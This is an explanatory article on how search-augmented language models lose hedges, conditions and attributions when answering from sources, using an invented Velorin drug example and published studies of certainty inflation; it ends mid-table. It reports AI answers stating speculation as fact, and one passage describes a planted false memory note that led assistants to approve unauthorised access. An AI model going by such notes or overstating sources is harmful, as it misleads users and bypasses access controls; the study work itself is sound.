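# Loss of hedges, conditions and hypothetical framing in answers from search-augmented language models

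## How a speculative source becomes a flat statement

A search-augmented language model looks up documents before it answers a question, then writes its answer from what it found. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is used in AI summaries in web search, chat assistants that browse, and company tools that answer from internal files. It gives a model access to facts that weren't in its training data, and it lets readers check an answer against its sources. But the answer can still present as fact something that a source offered as a possibility, a hypothesis or somebody's opinion.

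In an invented example, a web page about a drug in development contains the sentence "If the early signal holds, Velorin could cut relapses by a third." A user asks an assistant how much Velorin cuts relapses, and the assistant replies "by a third" and links to the page. The drug and number are correct and the link works, but the page's writer claimed only that Velorin might cut relapses by that much if an early result held up in further testing. The wording of the question makes the error easier to make, because "how much" presupposes a reduction and "by a third" is a grammatical answer.

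### What the wording carries

Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, divide a scientific statement into a proposition, such as "smoking causes cancer", and information about its epistemic status. Epistemic status is how much is known about whether the proposition is true, from nothing at all to accepted fact. In the Velorin sentence, the proposition is that the drug cuts relapses by a third, and the remaining words indicate how far to rely on it. "Source certainty" here means how firmly a source states a particular claim, judging by its wording and context. The assistant's reply is a flat assertion, meaning a claim with no hedge, condition or credited speaker.

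"Could" is a hedge, a word that weakens the writer's commitment. Chen and colleagues list "may", "might", "suggest", "appear" and "seem" among the common ones. "Could" also marks modality, which is the presentation of something as possible, probable, necessary or hypothetical instead of actual. "If the early signal holds" is a condition. The writer suggests a reduction only if the signal holds, and doesn't say whether it will. Conditions can also concern the past. "Velorin would have cut relapses had patients kept taking it" implies that patients stopped and that the reduction never happened. A page could also contain a reported claim, which the writer credits to someone else without endorsing it. "The manufacturer expects Velorin to cut relapses by a third" is an example, though it has no "may" or "could" in it.

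Chen and colleagues note that citing a source can itself count as a hedge, because it shifts the burden to the original author. This does not excuse the assistant's answer about Velorin, which links to the source of the figure but attributes to the page's writer a claim that the writer did not make.

Hedge words are an incomplete guide to certainty. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.55) between a sentence's certainty and the number of hedges in it. Their example is "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", which expresses strong doubt without a hedge word. One sentence can also contain several claims with different levels of certainty. Chen and colleagues quote a medical abstract that contrasts the "established role" of a bacterial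 infection in stomach disease with "conflicting results" among patients with HIV. An answer could report the first claim accurately and still misrepresent the second.

### From page to answer

A search-augmented system processes the Velorin sentence several times before a user sees anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists seven stages in a practical pipeline, from indexing the documents to showing sources beside the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of the kind companies now use and traced its errors to particular stages. Live web assistants go through much the same stages, with an extra step at the start to decide whether to search.

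**Splitting.** The system cuts each document into chunks, often a few sentences or a section long. It is good practice to let neighbouring chunks overlap a little and to store headings, dates and authorship with each one. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, a chunk boundary cut off the sentence saying that a travel company had introduced an online booking platform, and the system replied that the documents did not specify the platform. When a caveat is cut off, the answer doesn't show that anything is missing. The Velorin condition is in the same sentence as the number, so a split between sentences would not separate them. But if the page had opened its section with "The projections below rest on 40 patients" and given the figures two paragraphs later, a chunk with only the figures would look complete.

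**Searching.** Many systems search by embedding. An encoder model turns the question and every chunk into long lists of numbers, and the system fetches the chunks whose numbers point in nearly the same direction as the question's. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the directions coincide. It tracks topic far better than certainty. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used a strong general-purpose encoder to compare "Global warming is real" with three other sentences:

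| Compared sentence | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Global warming is a hoax. | 0.81 |
| There is no doubt that global warming is real. | 0.78 |
| There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real. | 0.72 |

The outright denial scored higher than the emphatic agreement. These are only a few illustrative sentences, but they suggest that a search for Velorin and relapses would retrieve "cuts", "could cut" and "does not cut" about equally well. When Truong and colleagues retrained the encoder, the hoax sentence's score fell to 0.39. In their training data, however, a hedged sentence counts as a close match for its unhedged version, so the retraining, if anything, pulls "could cut" and "cuts" closer together.

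A live assistant may also search for more than the user typed. Google describes a "query fan-out" in its AI search features, where the model generates several related queries and runs them simultaneously. For Velorin, those queries might return a press release, a conference abstract and a patient forum that state the same figure with different degrees of certainty.

**Ranking.** A second model, the reranker, usually scores each candidate passage against the question, and only the top few go forward. The reranker doesn't change the text, but its choice of passage can determine how certain the answer sounds. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The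 discussion had the lowest average in six of the journals. The two journals covering the humanities and social sciences showed little difference between sections. All eight journals belong to one publisher, and a single model did the rating, with no human ratings for comparison. Thelwall considers human ratings unnecessary because the study aimed to learn how a language model reads the sections. A system that picks an abstract over a discussion, or can only get the abstract because the rest is behind a paywall, may therefore start from the more strongly worded version.

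Some systems trim or summarise passages before the answering model reads them. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes a filtering option in which the model writes and runs code to keep only relevant search results. Filtering can drop a caveat that looks irrelevant, and rewriting is riskier still. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied a related setting, assistants that keep notes between sessions, and found that products which rewrite conversation into stored "facts" turned hedged remarks into flat ones, while a store that kept the text verbatim preserved the hedge.

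The answering model then writes a reply from the question, the passages that survived and what it learned in training. It can drop a hedge at this stage even when the passage includes the full sentence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from radiology. A report described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone as possibly explained by chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. A small language model, asked to paraphrase the report, attributed the space to the disease. A clinician relying on the paraphrase could start treating a condition that the radiologist had only raised as a possibility. Belem and colleagues found that expressed certainty shifted in up to 75% of the outputs they examined, depending on the model and the task.

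**Attaching citations.** Finally, the system links statements in the answer to pages, sometimes with a snippet of the supporting text. In Anthropic's sample response, the snippet breaks off mid-word but still includes the relevant fact, a birth date, because it comes at the start. A similar cut would leave the condition in the Velorin sentence intact, since the sentence opens with it. If the sentence ended with "if the early signal holds" instead, a snippet of the same length might show the user only the promise.

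### Three other faults

Developers already watch for invented content. When Leung and colleagues asked their system to summarise a patient's medical history, it added Parkinson's disease and its symptoms, although the record described generally good health before the current illness. A checker looking for such additions in the Velorin answer would find none, because the drug, the outcome and the number are all on the source page. Leung and colleagues sort RAG errors into sixteen types, but none is specific to dropping a source's uncertainty. The nearest is "misinterpretation", which they illustrate with a system that confused the court judgments on two defendants. They do not present the list as exhaustive, but a developer who worked through it could easily miss the Velorin fault.

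Citing the wrong page is a separate problem. If the assistant had linked to a page about Velorin's price, a user who clicked through would have found no claim about relapses and might have become suspicious. The page it did link to contains the words "relapses by a third", so a user skimming for the number would probably be reassured.

People most often confuse this fault with poor calibration, because both involve confidence. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration describes the model's own confidence over many answers, while source certainty concerns one claim on one page. A model's training might justify its confidence about Velorin, and the model could still misreport a page whose writer was unsure.

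Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both truth and calibration, and their definition makes the separation easy to see. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change between an original text and a model's version of it is then

δ = c(model's version) − c(original)

δ is positive when the new text expresses more certainty than its source (inflation) and negative when it expresses less (deflation). The formula does not account for whether the claim is true or how sure the model is.

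The flat answer about Velorin could turn out to be true and still misreport the page. Suppose the full trial ends next year and relapses fall by exactly a third. The assistant was right about the drug, but it told the user that a result existed when there was only an early signal. Now suppose the trial finds no effect, and the assistant had instead written "Velorin could cut relapses by a third if an early signal holds." That reply would have reported the page accurately, even though the reduction never happened. Grading either reply against the trial would therefore measure how the drug turned out, not how accurately the assistant reported the page.

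A firmly worded source is not necessarily well founded. Thelwall, drawing on earlier linguistic work, distinguishes how well the evidence supports a claim, how strongly its authors word it, and how far other researchers accept it. Source certainty refers to the strength of the wording. If the page's writer had overclaimed, an assistant that matched the wording would overclaim too.

### The human precedent

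People were dropping hedges from one another's work long before language models existed. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that scientists often omit hedges when they paraphrase claims from the literature. Journalists and press officers do it too. According to studies that Belem and colleagues cite, human writers exaggerate around 30% of the scientific findings they report in the media.

The most detailed case study, Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the research literature. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the belief and mapped the 675 citations used in them to support statements about it.

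The belief included a narrower claim that β amyloid builds up before anything else goes wrong in the muscle. Researchers made this claim in 27 papers, as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact, and gave 37 citations for it. One team had written that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited that team when it stated flatly that the deposits come before the small cavities that form in the fibres. The original team later wrote that its previous studies had "demonstrated" the order of events, and cited three papers, including the one that had used "may". Two of them contained only the hypothesis, and the third had nothing on the subject. Greenberg calls this "citation transmutation", the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone. He also counted nine "dead end citations" among the 37, which point to papers that contain no statement about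 timing. The assistant that links to the price page makes the same kind of citation.

Some of these claims also appeared in successful grant proposals. Greenberg obtained nine funded proposals from the US National Institutes of Health. In one, the applicants justified their line of research by calling the build-up an early event, and cited two papers. The first presented the idea only as a hypothesis, and the second called it likely, citing the first.

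Greenberg studied belief and ran no experiments on the muscle, so the timing claim may still be right. He documented a literature in which some papers state a claim flatly while citing papers that hedged it. If a search-augmented model drawing on such a literature retrieves one of the later, unhedged papers and copies the wording exactly, it will present a hypothesis as fact. Comparing its answer with the retrieved page won't reveal the missing hedge, because a human author dropped it years before.

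## Deciding what an answer must carry over from its sources

Testing a system for this fault, or training it out of a model, first requires writing down what a correct answer would contain. This seems easy for the Velorin sentence, where the answer should keep the "could" and the "if", but a test set needs hundreds of pages labeled by several people, who will disagree without rules. Medical text is a good place to start because doctors act on the difference between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia".

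### One claim at a time

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, built a collection of 1,200 hospital documents to test whether language models preserve a doctor's doubts. They labelled pairs made up of a cue, which is a word or phrase that shows how far the writer commits to a clinical claim, and a target, which is the claim it qualifies. In one example, a radiologist sees no large central filling defect on a scan but adds that "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded". The cue is "cannot be excluded" and the target is pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The same sentence contains a second pair, "no" and the filling defect, about which the radiologist is sure.

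No single label fits that sentence, and a label for a whole document would be worse. Du and colleagues' documents averaged 7.65 pairs and 3.54 different levels of certainty. Excluding documents with fewer than two levels and favouring those with more raised the second figure, but even two levels are too many for one label. If a page makes firm claims about Velorin's side effects and tentative ones about relapses, it has no overall level of certainty that an answer could copy.

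Sometimes even "Velorin could cut relapses by a third" needs to be split into the effect and its size. Pei and Jurgens labelled six aspects of scientific findings separately, including number, extent, probability and condition. Sentences that expressed doubt about probability got much lower overall certainty ratings, while those that expressed doubt about a number or an extent got only slightly lower ones. A labeller who gives one overall rating could therefore miss the difference between "up to a third" and "a third".

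### The five-level clinical scale

Du and colleagues sort their pairs into five levels. The clinical examples below use their cue words, and the Velorin sentences are invented equivalents.

| Level | What the writer conveys | Clinical example | Velorin equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain absent | It is not there | No evidence of pneumonia | Velorin does not cut relapses |
| Probable present | More likely than not | Likely pneumonia | Velorin probably cuts relapses |
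| Possible present | One reasonable possibility | Possible pneumonia | Velorin may cut relapses |
| Indeterminate or unresolved | The information does not settle it | The adrenal nodule is indeterminate | It is unclear whether Velorin cuts relapses |
| Non-asserted | Something to check, with no view either way | Workup for pneumonia | A trial will test whether Velorin cuts relapses |

An answer passes if it keeps the source's level of certainty, even if the wording changes. It can turn "may" into "might", or shorten "may possibly cut" to "may cut", without misreporting the source.

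People struggle to be consistent when a scale has more than five levels. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 online workers which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Pei and Jurgens reached 0.67 on a six-point scale with annotators who had passed a screening test and completed several rounds of practice and discussion. The two tasks differ, so training may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is still a good reason to budget for training.

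Cue words alone don't determine the level. Du and colleagues' full list puts "possible" and "could be" under both "possible present" and "non-asserted". "Concerning for" is a "probable" cue in their summary of the scale but a "possible" cue in the full list. Their instructions for a model resolve the first conflict by counting any phrase that expresses a current possibility as possible and limiting "non-asserted" to things to check. A specification needs definitions and tie-breaking rules of this kind, with cue words as examples.

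The scale has no level for a claim that the writer simply asserts, because Du and colleagues searched for cue words and a flat assertion has none. They recorded flat assertion only when a model turned a hedged finding into one, which happened often. A general specification needs "certain present" as a sixth level, since answers can also add doubt. If a page reports that a completed trial found a fall of a third, "Velorin may cut relapses" misreports it. Under a grading rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a summary is faithful only if the claim keeps its "epistemic strength intact", so a result described as confirmed in the document has to stay confirmed. Human writers add doubt too. Pei and Jurgens used a model to rate the certainty of 6,586 findings in research abstracts and in news reports of them, and the news versions were rated less certain on average.

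"Velorin is unlikely to cut relapses" does not fit the scale either. Labellers can solve this by recording the direction of the claim (it does, or it does not) separately from the level. They should also take care with "no evidence". Du and colleagues treat "no evidence of" as certain absence, which makes sense for a radiologist who has looked at the lungs. On a web page, "there is no evidence that Velorin cuts relapses" may mean only that nobody has run the trial. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist (2025) give a real example in *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. The assistant Perplexity found nothing on a broadcaster's site about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one.

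### What the scale leaves out

Hospital notes mostly concern one patient's condition, as the clinicians in charge see it. Web pages also contain forecasts, other people's opinions and jokes. Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, sort the markers in research articles into twelve groups:

- explicit statements ("remains controversial")
- modal verbs
- conditions
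- hypotheses
- predictions
- questions
- limits on generalising
- adverbs ("poorly understood")
- negations ("is not clear")
- personal belief
- conjecture ("seems to be")
- disagreement between studies

Several of these are not points on a line from sure to unsure. A claim can be firm and conditional, or firm and somebody else's. It works better to give them their own fields beside the level:

| Field | Entry for the Velorin sentence |
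|---|---|
| Claim and direction | Velorin cuts relapses by a third (it does) |
| Level | Possible |
| Condition | The early signal holds |
| Whose claim | The page's writer |
| Date | When the writer published the page |
| Population | Not stated |
| Kind of page | Factual |
| Place of the markers | Same sentence |

**Conditions.** A grader who checks only the level of certainty would pass "Velorin could cut relapses by a third", which keeps the "could" but drops the "if". Annotators may not regard a condition as a sign of doubt. Pei and Jurgens's annotators marked fewer than 10% of the conditions in scientific findings as uncertain, perhaps because most conditions just describe when a finding holds. The answer should state the condition whether or not it signals doubt, because the user needs to know it.

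**Counterfactuals.** The sentence "Velorin would have cut relapses had patients kept taking it" needs two entries. One records the writer's implication that Velorin did not cut relapses, and the other records that it would have if patients had kept taking it. "Velorin cuts relapses if patients keep taking it" fails because it turns a claim about what would have happened into a prediction about future patients.

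**Forecasts.** An answer that repeats a forecast should say who made it and when. In June 2025, according to Yezza and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot told a user that two stranded NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February". The astronauts were already back, so the answer was wrong even though it included the word "expected". If analysts wrote in January that they expected Velorin's approval by March, an assistant answering in June should present that as the analysts' January forecast and look for the outcome.

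**Reported claims and opinions.** Copilot also stated as fact a politician's claim, made in an interview, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. The politician expressed no doubt, so the level is "certain present", and the answer fails only because it doesn't say whose view this was. The attribution must also be correct. Google's Gemini attributed criticism of Viktor Orbán to the Swedish broadcaster SVT, which had not made it.

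Attribution is not an adequate substitute for a hedge. Kwon gave an access-control assistant a false note that a user called Alice was an administrator. Four of the five models tested approved unauthorised requests about as often when the note began "a user states" as when it presented the claim as fact. When the note described Alice as "probably" an administrator, approvals fell by half or more on all five. On most models, "reportedly" had much the same effect as presenting the claim as fact. A specification should therefore not accept "reportedly" where the source had "possibly".

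**Satire and fiction.** Perplexity cited De Speld, a Dutch satirical news site, on the Musk question without mentioning that it was satire. Satirists write in flat assertions, so the wording alone would not have revealed the satire. A spoof article in which Velorin eliminates relapses is evidence only about the spoof.

**Populations.** The population a claim covers matters whenever a reader would otherwise apply the claim to people the researchers didn't study. If Velorin's early signal came from adults with mild disease, an answer to a parent asking about a child has to mention that. ChatGPT told a user that there had been seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", but the figure was for the UK alone.

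### Why a list of hedge words is not enough

Pei and Jurgens's results are strong evidence against compiling a list of hedges and checking that each one survives, though that would take less work. They found a correlation of 0.55 between hedge counts and judged certainty, so the counts account for only about 30% of the variation in judged certainty (0.55 squared). A list would also miss "Further research is necessary" altogether. When they trained a simple statistical model on how often each hedge word occurred, its predictions for new sentences had essentially no correlation with human ratings (−0.02). The same kind of model reached 0.55 with access to every word, and a fine-tuned language model reached 0.63.

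Lists also produce false alarms. In "Patients may take Velorin with food", the word "may" grants permission and doesn't express doubt. Ningrum and colleagues cite a sentence in which high correlation scores "confirm hypothesis H3", so the word "hypothesis" refers to a confirmed result. Their software matches up to 89 phrase patterns and has a separate step for cases where the context cancels the apparent uncertainty. On 975 sentences, it found 96% of the uncertain ones, but about 29% of the sentences it flagged were not uncertain. It also missed some indirect wording, such as a statement that a study "needs to be replicated" with a larger sample. It was still slightly more accurate than the language models they compared it with, which are now several years old, so pattern matching is a reasonable way to find candidate sentences for people to check.

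A method that suits medical papers may do worse on the open web. In *You Should Probably Read This*, Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024) detected hedged sentences in Wikipedia with an F1 score of about 70 out of 100, a record for that test, while other researchers had reached 86 on biomedical text. F1 combines the share of hedged sentences found with the share of flags that are right. Wikipedia is harder partly because of "weasel words" such as "some believe". Both scores came from trained neural networks, which a list of hedge words alone is unlikely to beat.

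Some markers are far from the claim they qualify, but Du and colleagues looked for each cue only in the same sentence as its target. Suppose the Velorin page has a section headed "Hypotheses", and under it the sentence "Velorin cuts relapses by a third by calming overactive immune cells." The heading makes this a conjecture, though the sentence reads as an assertion on its own. Labellers therefore need the whole page, and the heading should apply to everything beneath it until the next heading of the same rank. A sentence can override the heading, as "A later trial confirmed the effect on immune cells" would. The same rule suits an "Opinion" banner or a disclaimer at the top of an article.

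### One writer speculates and another confirms

A search might return the original Velorin page and a later report of a completed trial in which relapses fell by 31%. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts disagreements among search results into types that include outdated information, conflicting opinions or research, and misinformation. Here the early projection is outdated, so the answer should be "Velorin cut relapses by 31% in a completed trial", with a link to the trial report. Dropping the "could" is legitimate because the answer now relies on a different source, but writing "by a third" and linking to the original page would not be. If two completed trials disagreed, that would be conflicting research, and the answer should give both results.

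The second writer must have separate evidence for the same claim, about the same drug, outcome and kind of patient. A news story that flatly states "Velorin cuts relapses by a third" and credits the first page provides no separate evidence. The papers that Greenberg traced came to present a hypothesis about muscle disease as fact in this way.

An assistant that always used the most cautious wording in its search results would keep describing a proven drug as speculative for as long as one old page stayed online. If it always used the firmest wording, it would repeat an overstatement from one careless rewrite even when every other source was more cautious.

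### Ten pages repeat one speculation

Suppose ten news sites carry the Velorin projection, all from one press release. The answer should treat them as one source and keep the press release's level of certainty and its condition: "Velorin could cut relapses by a third if an early signal holds, according to its manufacturer." Medical reviewers already work this way under the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing clinical evidence, which has them link several reports of one study and count the study once (*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, 2026).

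Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 news articles, a figure they consider a minimum. They also gave language models false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when given one report and 90% when given three identical reprints from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording. Telling the models that the identical reprints all came from one wire story cut Gemini's acceptance to zero but made no significant difference to phi4's. Most models tested in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) discounted exact repetition, but that offers limited protection when websites reword what they copy.

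Researchers can be misled in much the same way. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) traced the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for these figures contained original data. Recalculating the figures from the available data gave ranges of 18–50% for crops and 45–90% for water.

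Labellers will often be unable to tell where a claim began. Metales and colleagues' text-matching tool linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions reworded by three language models. Writing the pages for a test set is easier, because their origin is then known. For real pages, a site should count as a separate source only if its writer presents new data or reporting. If the original has disappeared and the copies differ in certainty, the most cautious copy is probably the best guide, though not a sure one. In the irrigation literature, 9% of citation paths turned a qualified claim into a flat one, and about 8% did the reverse.

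### The user wants one line

Brevity is usually a poor reason to drop a hedge. "Possibly by a third, if an early result holds up" fits a hedge and a condition into ten words. To save space, an answer can omit the drug's history, the trial's name and even the figure before it omits the level of certainty, the condition or the name of whoever made the claim. If there is still no room, it should leave out the claim and say only that the answer is uncertain. "Not yet known" is a fair answer to the question of how much Velorin cuts relapses, and it is as short as "By a third", which is wrong.

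Leaving out a finding does some harm, since a user who reads "not yet known" never learns that there was a promising signal. But that user can still ask a follow-up question, while one who reads "by a third" has no reason to. Du and colleagues count omitted findings separately from distorted ones, and a specification should do the same.

### The source is too cautious

Suppose the trial has succeeded but the manufacturer's page, on legal advice, still says only that Velorin "may help reduce relapses". If the search also returned the trial report, the model can use it in the answer. The case is harder if the search returned only the cautious page and the model learned about the trial in training. Yezza and colleagues want assistants to convey the certainty "that is warranted", which seems to allow the model to strengthen the wording.

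An assistant that remembers a successful trial of Velorin should not silently change the source's "may" to "does". A reader who followed the link would find a weaker claim than the one in the answer, and a grader could not tell whether the model had made an informed correction or lost the hedge. The model's memory might also come from ten copies of a press release. The best response is to search again for the trial itself. If that fails, the answer can say that the manufacturer states Velorin may reduce relapses, and that the assistant recalls a successful trial but has no source for it. Some answers will be more cautious than the evidence warrants, but that is acceptable because people can check them.

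An answer should also report an overstated claim as strongly as its source does. If the manufacturer states without evidence that Velorin cuts relapses by a third, the answer should attribute that claim to the manufacturer and add that the page gives no evidence for it. Weakening the claim to "may cut relapses" would misrepresent the manufacturer as cautious.

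## How often certainty changes when models summarise and rewrite

Most measurements of this fault come from studies where researchers give a model a text to summarise or rewrite. The model does no searching, so any change in certainty happens in the writing. Published error rates range from zero to about 75%, but researchers counted very different things, so a developer can't pick one and apply it to the Velorin page.

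### An early attempt with GPT-4

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024) believed that *Aligning Uncertainty* was the first study of how uncertainty carries over into summaries. They had GPT-4 summarise 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog, cutting each from about 650 words to about 150. GPT-4 also marked expressions of uncertainty in the articles and summaries and sorted them into five types, including conditions, beliefs and plain possibilities. Software then paired each marked part of a summary with the most similar passage in the article and checked whether that passage had a mark of the same type.

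Of the 632 marks in the summaries, 67% matched a mark in the article. For the rest, GPT-4 may have added uncertainty, changed its type or mislabelled one of the texts. The matched marks amounted to only 49% of those in the corresponding article passages, but fewer marks would be expected in summaries a quarter as long. Conditions were matched least often, in 12 of 35 cases. This suggests that the "if" in the Velorin sentence may not be preserved, though 35 cases are too few to rely on.

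The main weakness is that GPT-4 did the marking. Two linguists checked its work on 15 articles and found 58.8% of it correct. GPT-4 corrected all its mistakes after the linguists explained them, but only 80.4% of its marking was correct on two articles they hadn't corrected before. Its marking is too unreliable to support an error rate.

### One sentence at a time

Belem and colleagues avoided the pairing problem by giving models one sentence at a time to rewrite. They used 397 scientific findings that had received news coverage and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports written at a Boston hospital. An older scoring model had rated half of the X-ray sentences as certain and half as uncertain. Five language models paraphrased every sentence. The models also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of a New York Times journalist and the X-ray sentences for patients.

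Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, then compared each original with its rewrite without knowing which was which. It judged every pair in both orders, using a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B" with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Belem and colleagues counted any difference, slight or clear, as a distortion, but recorded no difference if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

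| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. On the scientific findings, Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised it 1.5 to 2.0 times as often as they lowered it, while gpt-5.4-nano (0.9) and Llama (1.0) were about even. On the X-ray sentences, gpt-5.4-nano had the highest ratio, at 3.0, and Llama was the only model that lowered certainty more often than it raised it (0.6). Whether a model tends to raise or lower certainty on one kind of text is therefore a poor predictor of what it does on another.

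In one example, the original finding was that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude's news version opened with "Scientists have discovered", while gpt-5.4-nano kept "provide evidence". In a radiology example, a cloudy area "concerning for pneumonia" became one "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia" in the version for patients.

The averages understate how often models make hedged sentences more certain. Belem and colleagues ranked the scientific findings by certainty and examined the top and bottom quarters separately. Every model except gpt-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain findings, and the models lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the most certain ones. Some asymmetry within each quarter is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. But the two quarters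 were the same size, so this alone can't explain why the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it overall. The Velorin sentence, with its "could" and "if", would probably fall in the least certain quarter.

Many of the counted changes were small. Belem and colleagues list Gemini's change from "We show" to "Our findings demonstrate" as an inflation of certainty, although few readers would act differently because of it. When they counted only clear differences, the rate for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%, but four of the five models still inflated certainty more often than they deflated it. The scoring model also wrongly reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs built to match in certainty, and nine of those were increases.

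The older scoring model, which rates each text separately, found changes in 25–42% of the science rewrites and 3–13% of the radiology ones. It probably misses some, since Belem and colleagues found that it often fails to detect increases in certainty. The rate of clear changes is more useful to a developer who mainly worries about misleading users, and it is still high for news rewrites, at up to one in six.

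Shortening explains only part of the inflated certainty. Hedges take up words, so a model that shortens a sentence may drop them to save space, and shorter rewrites did inflate certainty more often. But several models also inflated certainty in roughly half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

**Comparison with journalists.** Belem and colleagues applied the same scoring to the news sentences journalists had written about these findings and found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them. That is about half the rate of the best model on the news task and a third of the rate of the worst. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more than one sentence to work from. A reporter who had read the whole paper or interviewed its authors might have had good reason to use firmer wording. The models had only the one sentence, so any certainty they added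 had no support in their source.

### Larger models

For each field, Belem and colleagues took the task with the higher distortion rates (news rewriting for science, paraphrasing for radiology) and repeated it with larger models from three of the companies. Each cell lists the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Models | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase |
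|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano, gpt-5.4-mini, gpt-5.4 | 44.3, 39.5, 46.1 | 25.8, 11.1, 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 74.8, 66.8, 55.7 | 29.1, 27.0, 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.3, 69.5 | 24.3, 18.6 |

The larger Claude models did much better at news rewriting but barely better at radiology. The largest GPT model did slightly worse than the smallest at news rewriting. The larger Claude and Gemini models also have later version numbers, so size isn't the only difference. The low figures for gpt-5.4-mini could reflect bias towards its own output, since it also did the scoring, but the older scoring model also rated it better than gpt-5.4-nano.

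The overall rates combine rewrites that became more certain with those that became less certain. The full gpt-5.4 changed the certainty in 46.1% of the news rewrites but increased it in only 15.1%, so it must have reduced it in about 31%. Gemini 3.5 Flash increased certainty in 49.9%, slightly more than the smaller Gemini model. A developer who switched to a larger model and tracked only the overall rate could miss a change from one kind of error to the other.

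### Whole documents

People ask models to rewrite documents more often than single sentences, so Belem and colleagues extended their tests to 500 academic abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. They chose abstracts from 2020 because people, not language models, almost certainly wrote them. The scoring model matched the claims that appeared in both versions and compared their certainty. Claims that a model left out did not count as distorted.

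The five models changed the certainty of 15.0–24.8% of the matched claims in abstracts and 2.0–5.0% of the sentences in X-ray reports, much lower rates than in the sentence tests. Most sentences in an X-ray report are plain descriptions, such as "The right lung is clear", which give a model little to distort. Errors in abstracts were also more one-sided than those in the sentence tests, with inflation 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as deflation. In the X-ray reports, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. Belem and colleagues regard these results as preliminary because they have not checked the document scoring against independent human judgments.

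A low rate per claim can still mean that most documents contain an error. If a model has a 20% chance of changing each claim, and a summary contains five claims, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. (This assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be.)

Language models may also be removing hedges from published research. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use, and found that common hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Writers who polish their abstracts with a model could have caused that drop, but so could changes in research topics or writing fashions.

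**Hospital documents.** Du and colleagues got far worse results with clinical text. They gave three models six types of document, including discharge diagnoses, radiology findings and pathology reports, and asked for a handover summary for another clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. For each of the 9,184 cue–target pairs, they searched the output for the target, such as "pneumonia", and recorded any change in its certainty. The table gives the results for prompts with no special instruction to preserve uncertainty. The last two columns are percentages of the retained targets.

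| Model and task | Targets retained (%) | Same level (%) | Made definite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 33 | 34 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 47 | 39 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 48 | 38 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handover | 55 | 43 | 42 |
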